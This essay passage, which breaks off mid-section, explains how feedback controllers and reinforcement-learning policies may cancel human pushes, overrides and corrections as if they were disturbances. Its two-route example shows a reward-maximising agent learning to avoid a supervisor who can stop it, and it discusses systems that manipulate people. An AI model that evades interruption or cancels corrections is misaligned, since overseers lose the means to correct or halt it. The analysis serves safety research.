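# Disturbance rejection and human correction in feedback control and robust reinforcement learning

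## Disturbances, corrections and the controllers that receive them

Feedback control steers a machine by measuring what it does, comparing the measurement with a target and acting on the difference. Engineers use it in thermostats, cruise control, aircraft and robots, largely because a feedback controller can hold its target against unforeseen outside forces. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, now produces controllers that can do the same. But people also act on these machines from outside, sometimes to change what the machines are doing, and the controllers may then counteract those changes.

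Take a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. Its planned path runs too high above the table, and a person sitting nearby puts a hand on the arm and pushes it lower. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this as their running example. What does the controller do with the push? Under impedance control, which they describe as the most common scheme for robots that people touch, the answer fits on one line:

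motor torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness and B is the damping, so the arm behaves as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to the planned path. Leaving gravity aside, a steady push moves the arm off the path until K times the displacement balances the push, so doubling K halves the displacement. When the person lets go, the arm returns to the planned path, which carries the mug too high. To keep the mug low, the person has to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

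No term in that line represents the person. The push affects the motors only by changing the arm's position and velocity. In Losey and colleagues' equation of motion, the person's torque adds to the torque from the motors. A snagged cable that exerted the same torque would produce the same movement and response.

### The feedback loop

The arm has the same parts as any feedback loop. The reference, or setpoint, is the target value, such as the arm's planned path or the temperature set on a thermostat. A sensor measures the actual value, and the error is the difference between the two. The controller turns the error into a command, and an actuator (a motor, valve or heater) carries it out on the controlled body (the arm, or the air in a room). The sensor then measures the body again and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a robot.

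O'Reilly's *Disturbance Signals in Feedback Control Systems* describes disturbances as unwanted inputs that increase the system's error, such as wind gusts on the dish of a tracking radar or sea waves on the foil of a hydrofoil. Åström's (2019) lecture slides, *Feedback Fundamentals*, define a load disturbance as a signal that drives the system from its desired state. Both definitions identify a disturbance by its effect and set no condition on where it came from or whether anyone intended it.

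Standard design handles people's commands separately from disturbances where it can. Many controllers have two parts, and Åström explains that engineers design the feedback part to keep sensitivity to disturbances low and the feedforward part to give the desired response to commands, which arrive through the reference. He notes that in disk drives and atomic force microscopes only the error can be measured, so one design has to serve both purposes. The person at the table has a machine with a channel for commands but has, understandably, used the one through which disturbances enter.

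### Learned controllers

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a trained agent chooses actions from its observations. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup for a humanoid robot. Its policy takes in a task command (a motion to imitate or a walking velocity) and a short history of the robot's own joint and body measurements. Fifty times a second, it outputs target positions for the joints. These are the references for a classical control loop, in which a simple feedback controller at each joint drives the joint towards its target.

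The reward is the number that the training program returns after each step to score what happened. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one. In tasks of this kind much of the reward depends on how closely the robot follows its command, so an error costs reward whether a patch of ice caused it or a hand.

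Two training methods specifically aim to make policies more robust. Domain randomization trains a policy in simulations that randomly vary physical properties, such as friction and mass, and outside forces, such as pushes from different directions. A policy that collects reward across these variations has some chance of coping with a real floor, which won't exactly match any of the simulations. Adversarial training replaces the random variation with an opponent, usually a second network, that learns to choose the most harmful forces or actions while the policy learns to do its task despite them.

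Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoftMimic* that rewarding a robot for following a motion, while applying random pushes during training, in effect trains it to follow the same trajectory whatever force acts on it. This favors policies that are as stiff as possible. They also warn that soft joint controllers do not necessarily make a robot soft. In their experiments, a policy's stiffness depended most on its reward and training data. Li and colleagues similarly describe recent humanoid control as largely prioritizing accurate execution and treating outside effects as disturbances to reject.

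### Where a person can act on the loop

A push is only one of the ways in which someone can intervene. There are five entry points, that is, places where an input reaches the control loop:

- Reference. The person changes the target, by entering a new path, turning a dial or moving a joystick.
- Actuator or body. The person pushes the arm, or opens a window in a heated room. An override also enters here: a supervisor, or a program acting for one, replaces the action that an agent chose before it takes effect.
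- Sensor. The person changes what the loop measures, for instance by covering a camera or warming a thermostat with a hand.
- Controller settings. An engineer lowers the stiffness, rewrites the reward or retrains the policy.
- Power supply. Someone presses the emergency stop or pulls the plug.

Åström's basic diagram has three outside signals, which correspond to the first three places on the list: the reference, the load disturbance that acts on the process, and the noise that corrupts the measurement. New settings and a loss of power alter or halt the loop itself rather than travelling round it as signals. Åström advises students to understand where disturbances enter a system. This applies to corrections too, because the same wish can have opposite effects when expressed at two different entry points.

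### What separates a correction from a disturbance

This section starts with two provisional definitions. A disturbance is an input that moves a system away from its target and that the controller is built or trained to counteract. A correction is an input, in any physical form, by which a person tries to change what the system does.

A disturbance is defined by the controller's design and a correction by a person's purpose, so an input can be both, as the push on the mug arm is. A gust of wind or a person stumbling against the arm is only a disturbance, while a new setpoint is only a correction. Most of the difficulty arises with inputs that are both, when a person applies a force as a correction but the controller is designed to treat it like wind.

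Losey and colleagues express the difference between a disturbance and a correction mathematically. A robot that is unsure of the person's objective calculates how probable a push would be under each candidate. If the push is a random disturbance, every push is equally probable whatever the objective, so the robot learns nothing about the objective from it. If it is a correction, pushes that better serve the person's objective are more probable, so the push is evidence of what the person wants.

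The definitions are provisional for two reasons. A single push can be partly a correction and partly an accident, as when somebody lowers the mug on purpose but tilts it unintentionally. The definition of a correction also does not require the person to be right. A child who tugs the arm towards a hot stove is trying to change what it does, but few people would want the arm to yield. Whether cancelling a correction is a fault in the controller therefore has to be argued case by case.

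### Resisting, yielding and updating

A machine can respond to a push in several ways, and ordinary words such as "compliant" don't distinguish between them. A machine resists when it opposes the force to keep its body near its reference. It yields when it gives way to the force while the force lasts, then resumes its original task. It updates when it changes its task, goal or later behaviour because of a person's input.

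While a person is pushing on a robot arm, an observer can see whether it resists or yields, but can tell whether it has also updated its plan only after the person lets go. A test that ends at release therefore cannot distinguish yielding from updating. Losey and colleagues review the usual strategies for robots in contact with people: rejecting the force, going passive and letting the person lead, or behaving like a spring. In all of these, the robot returns to its planned trajectory once the person stops. They propose an arm that instead revises its estimate of the person's objective and replans the rest of the movement, and they tested this approach with participants on a real arm.

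Li and colleagues aim purely for yielding. They want a humanoid that follows its command in normal conditions, deviates without falling over when someone pulls it, and resumes the task when the pull ends. The original command stays in force throughout. When the task is to imitate a motion, the reference keeps advancing during the pull, and on release the robot rejoins the motion at the point it would have reached by then. This is a reasonable design for safe contact, since a robot that gives way presses less hard on whoever is holding it. But the person with the mug wanted a different path, and a yielding arm follows one only while the person keeps applying force.

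A machine can also update its behavior without yielding to a person's push. An arm with a force sensor could hold its position, record the push and then choose a lower path. Whether a machine yields is therefore poor evidence of whether it will act differently afterwards.

### Systems without models of people

The question bears on a 2019 post by Kumar and Garrabrant, then of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI), which called for more work on safe artificial general intelligence that does without "human models". The term covered models learned from what people say, choose or approve of, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking. Most safety research at the time relied on such models, because human preferences are hard to write down and designers don't have to do so if the system learns them.

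Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of people. Suppose a general AI designs a transit system for a city, and the people who examine the design approve of it. If the AI had no model of people, their approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If it had learned what people approve of, the design may suit the examiners better than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant call the lost check an independent audit. They concede that leaving out human models does not restore it completely, because designers who keep rejecting and debugging a system until it passes are also selecting, more weakly, for systems that fool them.

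The second reason is that mistakes in building a system do more damage when the system contains detailed knowledge of people. An objective with its sign accidentally reversed is worse if it refers to human welfare than if it refers to puzzles. They also think a system with an accurate psychological model is a short step from one that manipulates. If a system acts on an accurate copy of human values, an outsider can gain leverage by threatening those values. They also worry that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer. Finally, a system trained to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts, though they think this adds only a little risk.

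They did not consider the case for avoiding human models decisive, and wanted research without such models to proceed alongside research that uses them. They acknowledged that it is unclear how to specify a useful task without using knowledge of what people want, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever devised it. They listed safely interruptible agents among the existing lines of research that need no human model. These are learning agents designed so that human interruptions do not teach them to avoid being interrupted.

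The strongest reply is that excluding human models makes oversight harder. People can judge some results, such as whether a proof is valid, by standards that contain little information about themselves. But feedback on how a system reasons is full of human standards, and a system trained on it will learn something about the people who gave it. Excluding human models therefore means giving up much of that feedback and letting the system develop its own way of thinking, which may be strange and hard to check. On the other hand, if a system is not supposed to think about people at all, an inspector only has to find out whether it does, which should be easier than telling harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones. People who expect inspection to work well will tend to accept human models for the sake of oversight, while those who doubt it will see more merit in excluding them. Another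 objection is that a sufficiently capable system working in the world would learn about people anyway, because they are a prominent part of its surroundings.

This exchange is mostly about what a system might do with knowledge of people, or how people could supervise it without giving it that knowledge. The mug arm points to a problem that can arise without any such knowledge. A system needs some model of a person to manipulate them, but it can cancel what they do with just a reference, a sensor and enough authority (the largest force or movement it can command). A thermostat has no model of people, yet when someone opens a window to cool a stuffy room, it runs the heater for longer. The worry to be tested is that a far more capable system with no concept of people would cancel their interventions as it would cancel wind. If so, leaving out human models would lower the risk of manipulation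 but not the risk that the system cancels human interventions.

Control theory and reinforcement learning theory give predictions for idealised systems. Training experiments, tests of robots under load and studies with human participants can confirm or contradict those predictions. Accident investigations add cases from outside the laboratory in which automation opposed its operator.

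## What linear control theory predicts when a person pushes

A cart on a straight track is simpler than a robot arm and raises the same problem. The cart has a motor, a position sensor, a mass of 10 kg and friction of 20 N·s/m, or 20 newtons of drag for each metre per second of speed. A controller holds it at position zero, and positions to the right are positive. A person wants the cart to stand 4 cm to the right, so she pushes it that way with a steady 20 N, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

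The cart follows Newton's law:

10 × acceleration + 20 × velocity = motor force + push

The controller computes the motor force from the error (target minus measured position):

motor force = Kp × error + Kd × rate of change of error + Ki × accumulated error

The stiffness Kp is 500 N/m, the damping Kd is 80 N·s/m, and Ki starts at zero. Both equations are linear, so doubling every input doubles the motion, and two inputs together produce the sum of the motions each would produce alone. Most real machines behave this way only for small movements.

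Like the mug arm, the cart comes to rest where its stiffness balances the push, at 20/500 = 0.04 m. It stays there, 4 cm to the right and exactly where the person wants it, for as long as she keeps pushing.

Setting Ki to 500 N/(m·s) switches on integral action, a term that grows for as long as an error lasts. At 4 cm from the target, it grows by 20 N every second. The same push now moves the cart about 3.6 cm in the first half second, and then the cart creeps back. After a little over three seconds, it is within a millimetre of the target, although the person is still pushing just as hard. By then the integral term has grown to 20 N and balances her push without the stiffness term.

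When she lets go, the controller still applies that stored force. Losing a 20 N push to the right has the same effect on the cart as gaining one to the left, so the cart swings about 3.6 cm to the left before it settles at zero, although she wanted it 4 cm to the right. This arrangement is common. *The power of external-reset feedback* (2006), a Control Global trade article on process control, describes almost every controller as having integral action in some form.

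### The same wish at five entry points

Two quantities are enough to predict what happens when the person expresses her wish in some other way. Engineers describe each part of a loop by how strongly it passes on an input that swings back and forth at a given frequency. A steady input has frequency zero. Let P convert force on the cart into position, let C convert error into motor force, and let L = P × C be the effect of going once round the loop. Then

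S = 1/(1 + L)  and  T = L/(1 + L)

S is the sensitivity function and T the complementary sensitivity function. They always add up to 1. The position of the cart is

position = T × target + P × S × push − T × sensor error

and *Control Theory Tutorial* gives the matching formula for the error. A steady force on the free cart would move it without end, so for steady inputs P and L are infinite, S is 0 and T is 1. The product P × S then equals 1/C. Without integral action this is 1/500 of a metre per newton, which gives the 4 cm. With integral action C is infinite for steady inputs, and the push has no lasting effect.

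| Entry point | What the person does | Resting position, Ki = 0 | Resting position, Ki = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | sets the target to +4 cm | +4 cm | +4 cm |
| Body | pushes right with 20 N | +4 cm | 0 |
| Sensor | adds 4 cm to the reading | −4 cm | −4 cm |
| Controller settings | halves Kp | 0 | 0 |
| Power supply | cuts the motor's power and moves the cart by hand | +4 cm | +4 cm |

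Changing the sensor reading has the oddest result. If the person makes the sensor read 4 cm too high, perhaps to indicate where the cart should be, the controller drives the cart left until the reading is zero. Someone who knew the sign convention could subtract 4 cm instead and move the cart where she wants it, but only by giving the controller a false measurement.

Changing the controller's settings does not move a cart that is at rest at its target, but it does change how far a push moves the cart. With integral action, any positive Ki that keeps the loop stable still returns the cart to its target against a steady push, and a smaller Ki only makes the return slower. For the push to have a lasting effect, an engineer would have to switch off the integral term.

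Cutting the motor's power breaks the feedback loop, so the person can roll the cart 4 cm to the right and it will stay there. This fails if the machine has a spare motor with its own supply and controller, because such a system is designed to keep working after losing one actuator, whatever the reason. It can also fail later if an emergency stop cuts the motor's power but leaves the controller's computer running with the target still at zero. Ten seconds at 4 cm then adds 200 N to the integral term, and if the power returns and the motor is strong enough, the cart overshoots zero by more than 35 cm to the left. Control Global warns of the same problem in process plants, where a controller that keeps integrating while its loop is open disturbs the process once the loop closes.

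Schuster's (2023) lecture slides, *Multivariable Robust Control*, also give a formula for the controller's command, from which the motor force in response to a push on the body is −T × push. The same T that makes the cart follow its target therefore makes the motor oppose the person. When T equals 1, the cart follows a steady target completely and the motor counters a steady push with an equal and opposite force. T also determines how much sensor noise reaches the output, according to a course text from MIT OpenCourseWare.

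An engineer using only error feedback therefore can't build a cart that both tracks its setpoint closely and leaves slow pushes unopposed. Adding a separate feedforward part partly avoids this problem, because it can follow commands while the feedback stays soft. The other standard remedy is to separate signals by frequency. Lanari, in *Performance*, resolves the conflict between commands and sensor noise this way, because commands are mostly slow and noise is mostly fast. This helps less when a person pushes the cart, because pushes and commands are both slow.

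### A person who pushes harder

So far the push has been constant. A person who sees the cart creeping back will push harder. Suppose her force grows by 500 N per second for each metre the cart is short of 4 cm. She is then also applying integral action, with the same gain as the controller but a different target.

The cart settles at 2 cm, halfway between the two targets. Both sides then have an error of 2 cm, so each adds 500 × 0.02 = 10 N every second, in opposite directions. The cart stands still, but after ten seconds each side is exerting over 100 N, mostly to cancel the other's force. If she reacted twice as fast, the cart would settle at about 2.7 cm instead, but the forces would still grow without limit.

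The person and the motor cannot keep pushing harder against each other indefinitely. If the person reaches the limit of her strength first, her push becomes constant and the controller brings the cart back to zero. If the motor reaches its limit first, the cart moves to the right, and how neatly she can stop it at 4 cm depends on her reactions, because a motor at its limit provides neither stiffness nor damping. At Nagoya in 1994, an airliner's crew and its autopilot opposed each other in a similar way before the aircraft crashed.

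Whether the person or the controller prevails depends on the controller's authority, and a low limit favours the person. If the motor is capped at 15 N and she pushes with a steady 20 N, the remaining 5 N accelerates the cart to the right until friction balances it at a speed of 5/20 = 0.25 m/s. She overpowers the controller, but the cart drifts past the 4 cm mark where she wanted it and keeps going. To hold it there, she has to reduce her push to exactly 15 N.

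Meanwhile the integral term keeps growing, though the motor can't deliver any of the extra force, a problem engineers call windup. *PID Windup*, a teaching module from Calerga, describes the feedback loop as "broken" during saturation and says a large overshoot results. When the cart is one metre from its target, its integral term grows by 500 N per second. After the person lets go, the term shrinks only while the cart is to the left of its target. Before the cart can rest there again, the error accumulated on the left must offset the error accumulated on the right. Designers usually prevent windup by stopping the accumulation when the actuator reaches its limit. A cart with that protection still drifts, but returns without the long swing to the left.

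### Cancelling a push without knowing its cause

A stiffer controller would have reduced the 4 cm displacement but not removed it. Integral action removes it entirely, and the internal model principle explains why. The principle takes its name from Wonham and Francis (1976), *The internal model principle of control theory*, and Wonham (2018), *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it in elementary terms. Error feedback alone needs high gain to make the final error small, but combining it with a model of whatever generates the outside signal can reduce the error to exactly zero, even when the machine's own parameters are somewhat off.

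"Generator" here means an equation that the signal satisfies. A steady push satisfies the equation

rate of change of push = 0

and so does the integral term whenever the error is zero. This is why the term can sit at 20 N with no error to sustain it. A push that swings back and forth once a second satisfies a different equation, that of an oscillator, and integral action does not cancel it. The controller would need an oscillator tuned to the same frequency. In the wording of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the controller has to embed "a dynamical copy of the signal generator".

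The copy does not include the source or the size of the push. Feedback supplies the size, and the same integrator cancels a steady 20 N whether it comes from a hand, a hanging weight or a sloping track. A controller can therefore cancel a person's steady corrections completely without any concept of a person.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind modern proofs of the principle and doubt several of them. The proofs assume that the outside world is autonomous, meaning that nothing the controller or the machine does can affect it. They also assume that once the machine is on target, the controller runs without reference to the machine's state. Baltieri and colleagues observe that a controller coping with noise inside a margin of error violates this, because it has to keep reacting. They find it hard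 to motivate the last assumption, that each state of the outside world determines the state of everything else.

The requirement of autonomy matters most for corrections. Wonham likens the outside world to an orchestra and the controlled machine to an attentive but passive audience. A person who pushes harder when the cart creeps back is like an orchestra that responds to its audience, so the theorem does not cover her. In the contest at 2 cm, the controller contains the right model for a steady push but fails to return the cart to zero, because its own resistance makes her push rise steadily. Adding a second integral term, which integrates the accumulated error, gives the controller a model of a steadily rising push. If the term's gain is low enough for stability, the cart returns to zero, and both forces grow by 20 N each second, twice as fast as before.

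Many controllers reach the same result by estimating the push explicitly. A disturbance observer is a program that compares how the machine moved with how it should have moved, and attributes the difference to an outside force. For the cart,

estimated push = 10 × acceleration + 20 × velocity − motor force

with some smoothing, since measured acceleration is noisy. The controller then subtracts the estimate from its command. Everything missing from the model ends up in this one number. A track that slopes down to the right by about 12 degrees yields the same 20 N as the person does. If somebody has secretly loaded the cart with 5 kg of bricks, an acceleration of 1 m/s² to the right appears as a 5 N push to the left. When the person pushes and the track slopes too, the observer reports the sum.

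The observer can also track pushes that don't match its model. Working at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Hannan simulated a simple mass in *On the Observed Robustness of Disturbance-Observers*. One observer was designed for a disturbance made up of a constant plus a steady ramp. As its design would suggest, it recovered after a constant disturbance jumped from −0.5 to 1.0, but it also tracked a slow sine wave quite well. Another observer was designed for a sine wave and still tracked a constant that jumped. Hannan explains that the observer keeps correcting its estimate from the current error, so the quantities modeled as constants continually change to fit the data. Accuracy worsens as the disturbance gets faster relative to the observer.

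These simulations use one accurately known mass and noise-free signals, so they support only the modest claim that exact cancellation needs the right generator, while good approximate cancellation often doesn't. A controller can therefore cancel most of a person's correction even if its designers never anticipated it. An engineer could instead use the same estimate of the push to move the target. If the controller divided the estimate by 500 and added the result to the target, the cart would move 4 cm to the right for every 20 N of push.

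### Does a good regulator need a model?

A better-known result seems to require much more of a controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that designing a regulator requires making a model of the system it regulates, and they drew the same conclusion about the brain. If they were right in the ordinary sense of "model", a machine that regulated its surroundings well among people would have to contain a model of people.

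In their setup a system and a regulator jointly determine an outcome. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

H = −Σ p × log p

is as small as possible, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy measures scatter and is zero if the outcome is always the same. The proof is short. Suppose that, in one state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common makes the distribution more uneven and lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. Hence all the actions that it takes in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. What remains is a regulator whose action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

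They acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. They also distinguished regulators that act on the cause of an error from those that act only on the error itself, which they considered primitive. A cow's brain can raise her body heat as soon as her skin feels an icy draught, while a purely error-driven reflex has to wait for her blood to cool. The cart's integral controller is also error-driven. It eventually cancels the push completely, but only after the cart has moved 3.6 cm.

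Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the word "model" means almost nothing here. A regulator that simply copied the system's state to its output would count as a model, and so would a plain spring, whose force is a function of the cart's position. The proof also gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator doesn't need to reconstruct it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 post, points out that the theorem constrains the regulator's behaviour but leaves its internal structure open, as long as the inputs and outputs match.

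Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a cart that always ends up jammed against the right-hand wall has an outcome entropy of zero. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same point with a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with trash. Someone replied in defense of the measure that one can choose which variable to regulate, and so turn a goal into a problem of lowering entropy. That seems right, but whoever chooses the variable must still decide what is good.

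The theorem can be repaired, but the repaired version depends on an observer's interpretation. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call a machine a good regulator if some set of acceptable joint states of the machine and its surroundings exists that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its surroundings, which update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. On this interpretation, the machine in each internal state "believes" that its surroundings are in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state. On this view, the cart's integral term at 20 N to the left amounts to a belief that something is pushing to the right with 20 N. A different observer may interpret it differently.

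The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one unchanging belief. It holds a door open against a draught or a person who wants it shut, but we wouldn't expect it to contain a theory of either. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Their theorem covers both, so it gives no reason to expect a rich model in any particular machine.

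Even so, some writers still accept the original claim without qualification. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of machine consciousness, grants that regulation requires internal models and credits a thermostat with a model of room temperature. It argues that such a model doesn't make a thermostat conscious, and accepting the claim doesn't weaken that argument. But a designer who accepts the claim might wrongly assume that a machine without a model of people cannot resist them.

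Wentworth identifies conditions under which an optimal regulator must build a real model. Information has to arrive in stages, the regulator has to have a reason to limit how much it stores, and later information has to determine which of many different tasks the regulator faces. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible then has to keep exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen. The cart's controller has only one task, so it doesn't meet the last condition. A general-purpose machine might meet all three, which lends some support to the objection to Kumar and Garrabrant that a capable system would learn about people anyway. The theorem doesn't establish how such a machine would respond to a push.

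### Limits on what a controller can cancel

No controller can cancel every disturbance. Automatic Control LTH's lecture *Fundamental Limitations* (2019) lists model errors, measurement noise and limits on the control signal as upper bounds on bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which feedback is effective. Delay also limits bandwidth. With the settings above, a delay of about an eighth of a second between measurement and motor force would make the cart swing back and forth ever more widely. A designer faced with such a delay has to accept a softer controller, which resists a person less.

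The limits are easiest to see if the person rocks the cart instead of leaning on it. These are the displacements to either side for a push that swings between 20 N right and 20 N left:

| Push | Ki = 0 | Ki = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 20 N | 4.0 cm | 0 |
| One cycle per minute | 4.0 cm | 0.4 cm |
| One cycle every 10 seconds | 4.0 cm | 2.3 cm |
| One cycle every 1.9 seconds | 3.9 cm | 4.7 cm |
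| One cycle per second | 3.1 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Two cycles per second | 1.2 cm | 1.2 cm |

Integral action resists slow pushes but makes the cart slightly easier to move with pushes that repeat about once every second or two. Fast pushes barely move the cart with or without integral action, because the cart is too heavy to follow them.

The integral term cannot reduce the effect of slow pushes without increasing the effect of pushes at other frequencies. S is the ratio between the motion a push causes with the controller on and the motion it would cause with the motor off, so feedback helps where the magnitude of S is below 1 and hurts where it is above 1. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found that the total of log |S| over all frequencies is fixed. For the cart, the total is −4π with or without the integral term. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because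 pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) traces such limits to the system's poles and zeros, numbers that describe how its motions grow or die away and which inputs it blocks.

The cart is a favorable case because its equations leave out the lag of a real motor. With that lag included, the budget for a machine that is stable on its own is zero, so reductions in one range require equal increases elsewhere. For a machine that would fall over without control, such as a standing humanoid, the budget is positive, and feedback has to amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them on this measure. So there will usually be some rhythm at which a person's pushing moves the machine more than its designers would like. Rocking the cart at that rhythm would be a poor way to correct it, because rocking moves it back and forth,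 whereas the person at the track wants it to stand still somewhere else.

H-infinity control, a design method from the 1980s, makes the worst rhythm its target. The designer gathers all outside signals into one input and all unwanted effects into one output, and looks for the controller with the smallest possible worst-case gain between them:

worst-case gain = the largest ratio of output size to input size, over all frequencies

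This criterion favours the version without integral action when applied to the cart's displacement alone. That version's worst case is a steady push, which displaces the cart by 2.0 mm per newton. With integral action, the worst case is a push that oscillates once every 1.9 seconds, which displaces the cart by about 2.3 mm per newton. In practice, designers weight the frequencies they care about, and enough weight on slow disturbances makes the criterion favour integral action.

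H-infinity design can be described equivalently as a game in which the controller minimises the error while an opponent picks the disturbance that maximises it. Adversarial training in reinforcement learning plays out a similar game by trial and error. In both, a person who pushes on the machine takes the opponent's place, whether or not she is hostile. The objective does not reward the controller for letting a well-meant push succeed, and a design that keeps the error small under the worst push of a given size keeps it at least as small under every other push of that size, including hers.

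### From the cart to learned policies

A neural network policy has no explicit Kp or Ki, but near one posture and for small enough pushes, an engineer can approximate it with a linear controller and calculate S and T from the approximation. The results may no longer hold once a push is large enough to make the robot take a step. A humanoid might resist a 20 N push stiffly and give way at 100 N, or do the reverse, and no linear controller could reproduce either behavior.

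A policy can cancel steady pushes of various sizes exactly only if it has memory or some measurement that reveals the load, and this prediction does not depend on linearity. Suppose a policy chooses the cart's motor force from the current position and velocity only. Whenever the cart is at rest on the target, the policy receives the same two numbers and commands the same force, which can balance only one value of steady push. Under any other steady push, the cart has to rest somewhere else. Many robot policies receive more information, such as the short history of measurements that Li and colleagues feed to theirs. Whether training turns such inputs into anything like integral action is an empirical question, and Wonham explicitly leaves learning outside the scope of his theorem.

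The cart example suggests a test that doesn't require opening up the network. An experimenter can push on the robot with a steady force for several seconds and watch whether the displacement stays constant or shrinks, then let go and watch whether the robot returns smoothly or lurches towards the other side. Integral action or a disturbance observer would produce a shrinking displacement followed by a lurch. Brief shoves alone would miss this, because the cart moves almost as far in the first half second with integral action as without it.

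The cart's gains also stay fixed however often someone pushes it. But an agent that keeps learning while people intervene learns from the interventions too, so its resistance to the next one may change.

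## What reinforcement learning theory predicts when a person overrides

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state. P gives the probability of each possible next state, and R gives the reward. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted reward.

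This description does not distinguish people from the rest of the environment. If somebody blocks a corridor half the time, P includes that as a probability of one half, as it would if a door stuck half the time.

Designers rarely know P exactly. A robust Markov decision process therefore replaces it with a set of transition models, for instance one for every mass that a vehicle might have, and scores each policy by its worst case:

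robust value of a policy = its lowest expected discounted reward under any model in the set

The optimal robust policy has the highest worst-case value. Finding it is close to the game in H-infinity control, except that the opponent chooses a transition model rather than a disturbance.

### Takeover as a worst case

It is often unclear where the set of models should come from, as Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, point out. They let an adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at every step:

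executed action = agent's action with probability 1 − α, adversary's action with probability α

The adversary chooses whatever lowers the reward most. Tessler and colleagues prove that this is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, in which the single number α defines the whole set of models. In their other version the adversary adds to the action:

executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

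They compare replacement to a sudden push and addition to a constant force, such as extra weight.

The agent's options differ between addition and replacement. Suppose both sides can choose forces of up to 100 N in either direction and α is 0.1. With addition, the adversary contributes at most 10 N, which the agent can cancel by commanding about 11 N the other way. With replacement, the agent has no influence over the step it loses. It can only avoid situations in which a lost step would do serious damage, such as being near the edge of a cliff, and recover afterwards.

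Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots under both versions, then tested them with altered body masses and randomly replaced actions. In most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary training, even when nothing interfered. On a pole-balancing task, the replacement version did worse, possibly because a strong adversary prevents the agent from learning to balance.

A human override has the same form as an adversary replacing the policy's action, except that a person chooses the substitute. The optimal policy maximises its reward under the worst possible substitutes, so it collects at least that much under any person's substitutes. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes an adversary that takes control with "at most" a given probability, which includes rarer takeovers. If a supervisor takes control for one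 step to draw the robot away from its task, the policy heads back to the task on the next step, as it would after a gust of wind.

Unlike the adversary, a person who overrides a policy does not aim to minimise its reward. A driving instructor who brakes before a collision raises the learner's reward, while a policy built for the worst case is prepared for an instructor who steers into the wall. Human takeovers also last longer. In Tessler and colleagues' model, the adversary takes control at each step independently with probability α, so at α = 0.1 each takeover lasts 1.1 steps on average. At fifty steps a second, a person who takes over for two seconds replaces a hundred actions in a row, which is practically impossible in the model.

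The most important difference is that α is the same in every state, so the agent cannot make a takeover less likely and has no reason to try. Real supervisors stand in particular places and use particular buttons, and an agent can learn to keep away from them.

### Two routes past a supervisor

An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can take an unsupervised six-step route or a four-step route with a supervisor at a doorway halfway along. At the doorway, the supervisor tosses a coin and lets the agent pass if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he replaces the agent's next action, "forward", with "turn aside", which takes it into a side bay. He then replaces every later action with "stay", so the agent never leaves.

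A reward four steps away is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and one six steps away is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531. The agent completes the short route only half the time, which lowers that route's value to 0.328. An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects therefore takes the detour. It would do so whenever the chance of being stopped on the short route was above 19 percent.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, leads to the opposite choice. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. After each step it moves the entry for the action that took effect towards

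reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Suppose all entries start at zero. Each time the supervisor lets the agent through, the entry for "forward" in the doorway moves towards 0.81, the value of a reward two steps away. When he overrides it, the agent turns aside instead, and the algorithm updates only the entry for "turn aside". The highest Q-value in the doorway is therefore 0.81 however often he intervenes. Discounted back to the start, the short route has a value of 0.656 and the detour 0.531, so the agent keeps walking into the doorway.

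The table correctly shows that turning aside leads to a bay with no reward and that going forward, when it happens, leads to the goal. It has no entry for how often "forward" becomes "turn aside".

### Four objectives, two responses

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of this difference. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a sixth part to the usual five:

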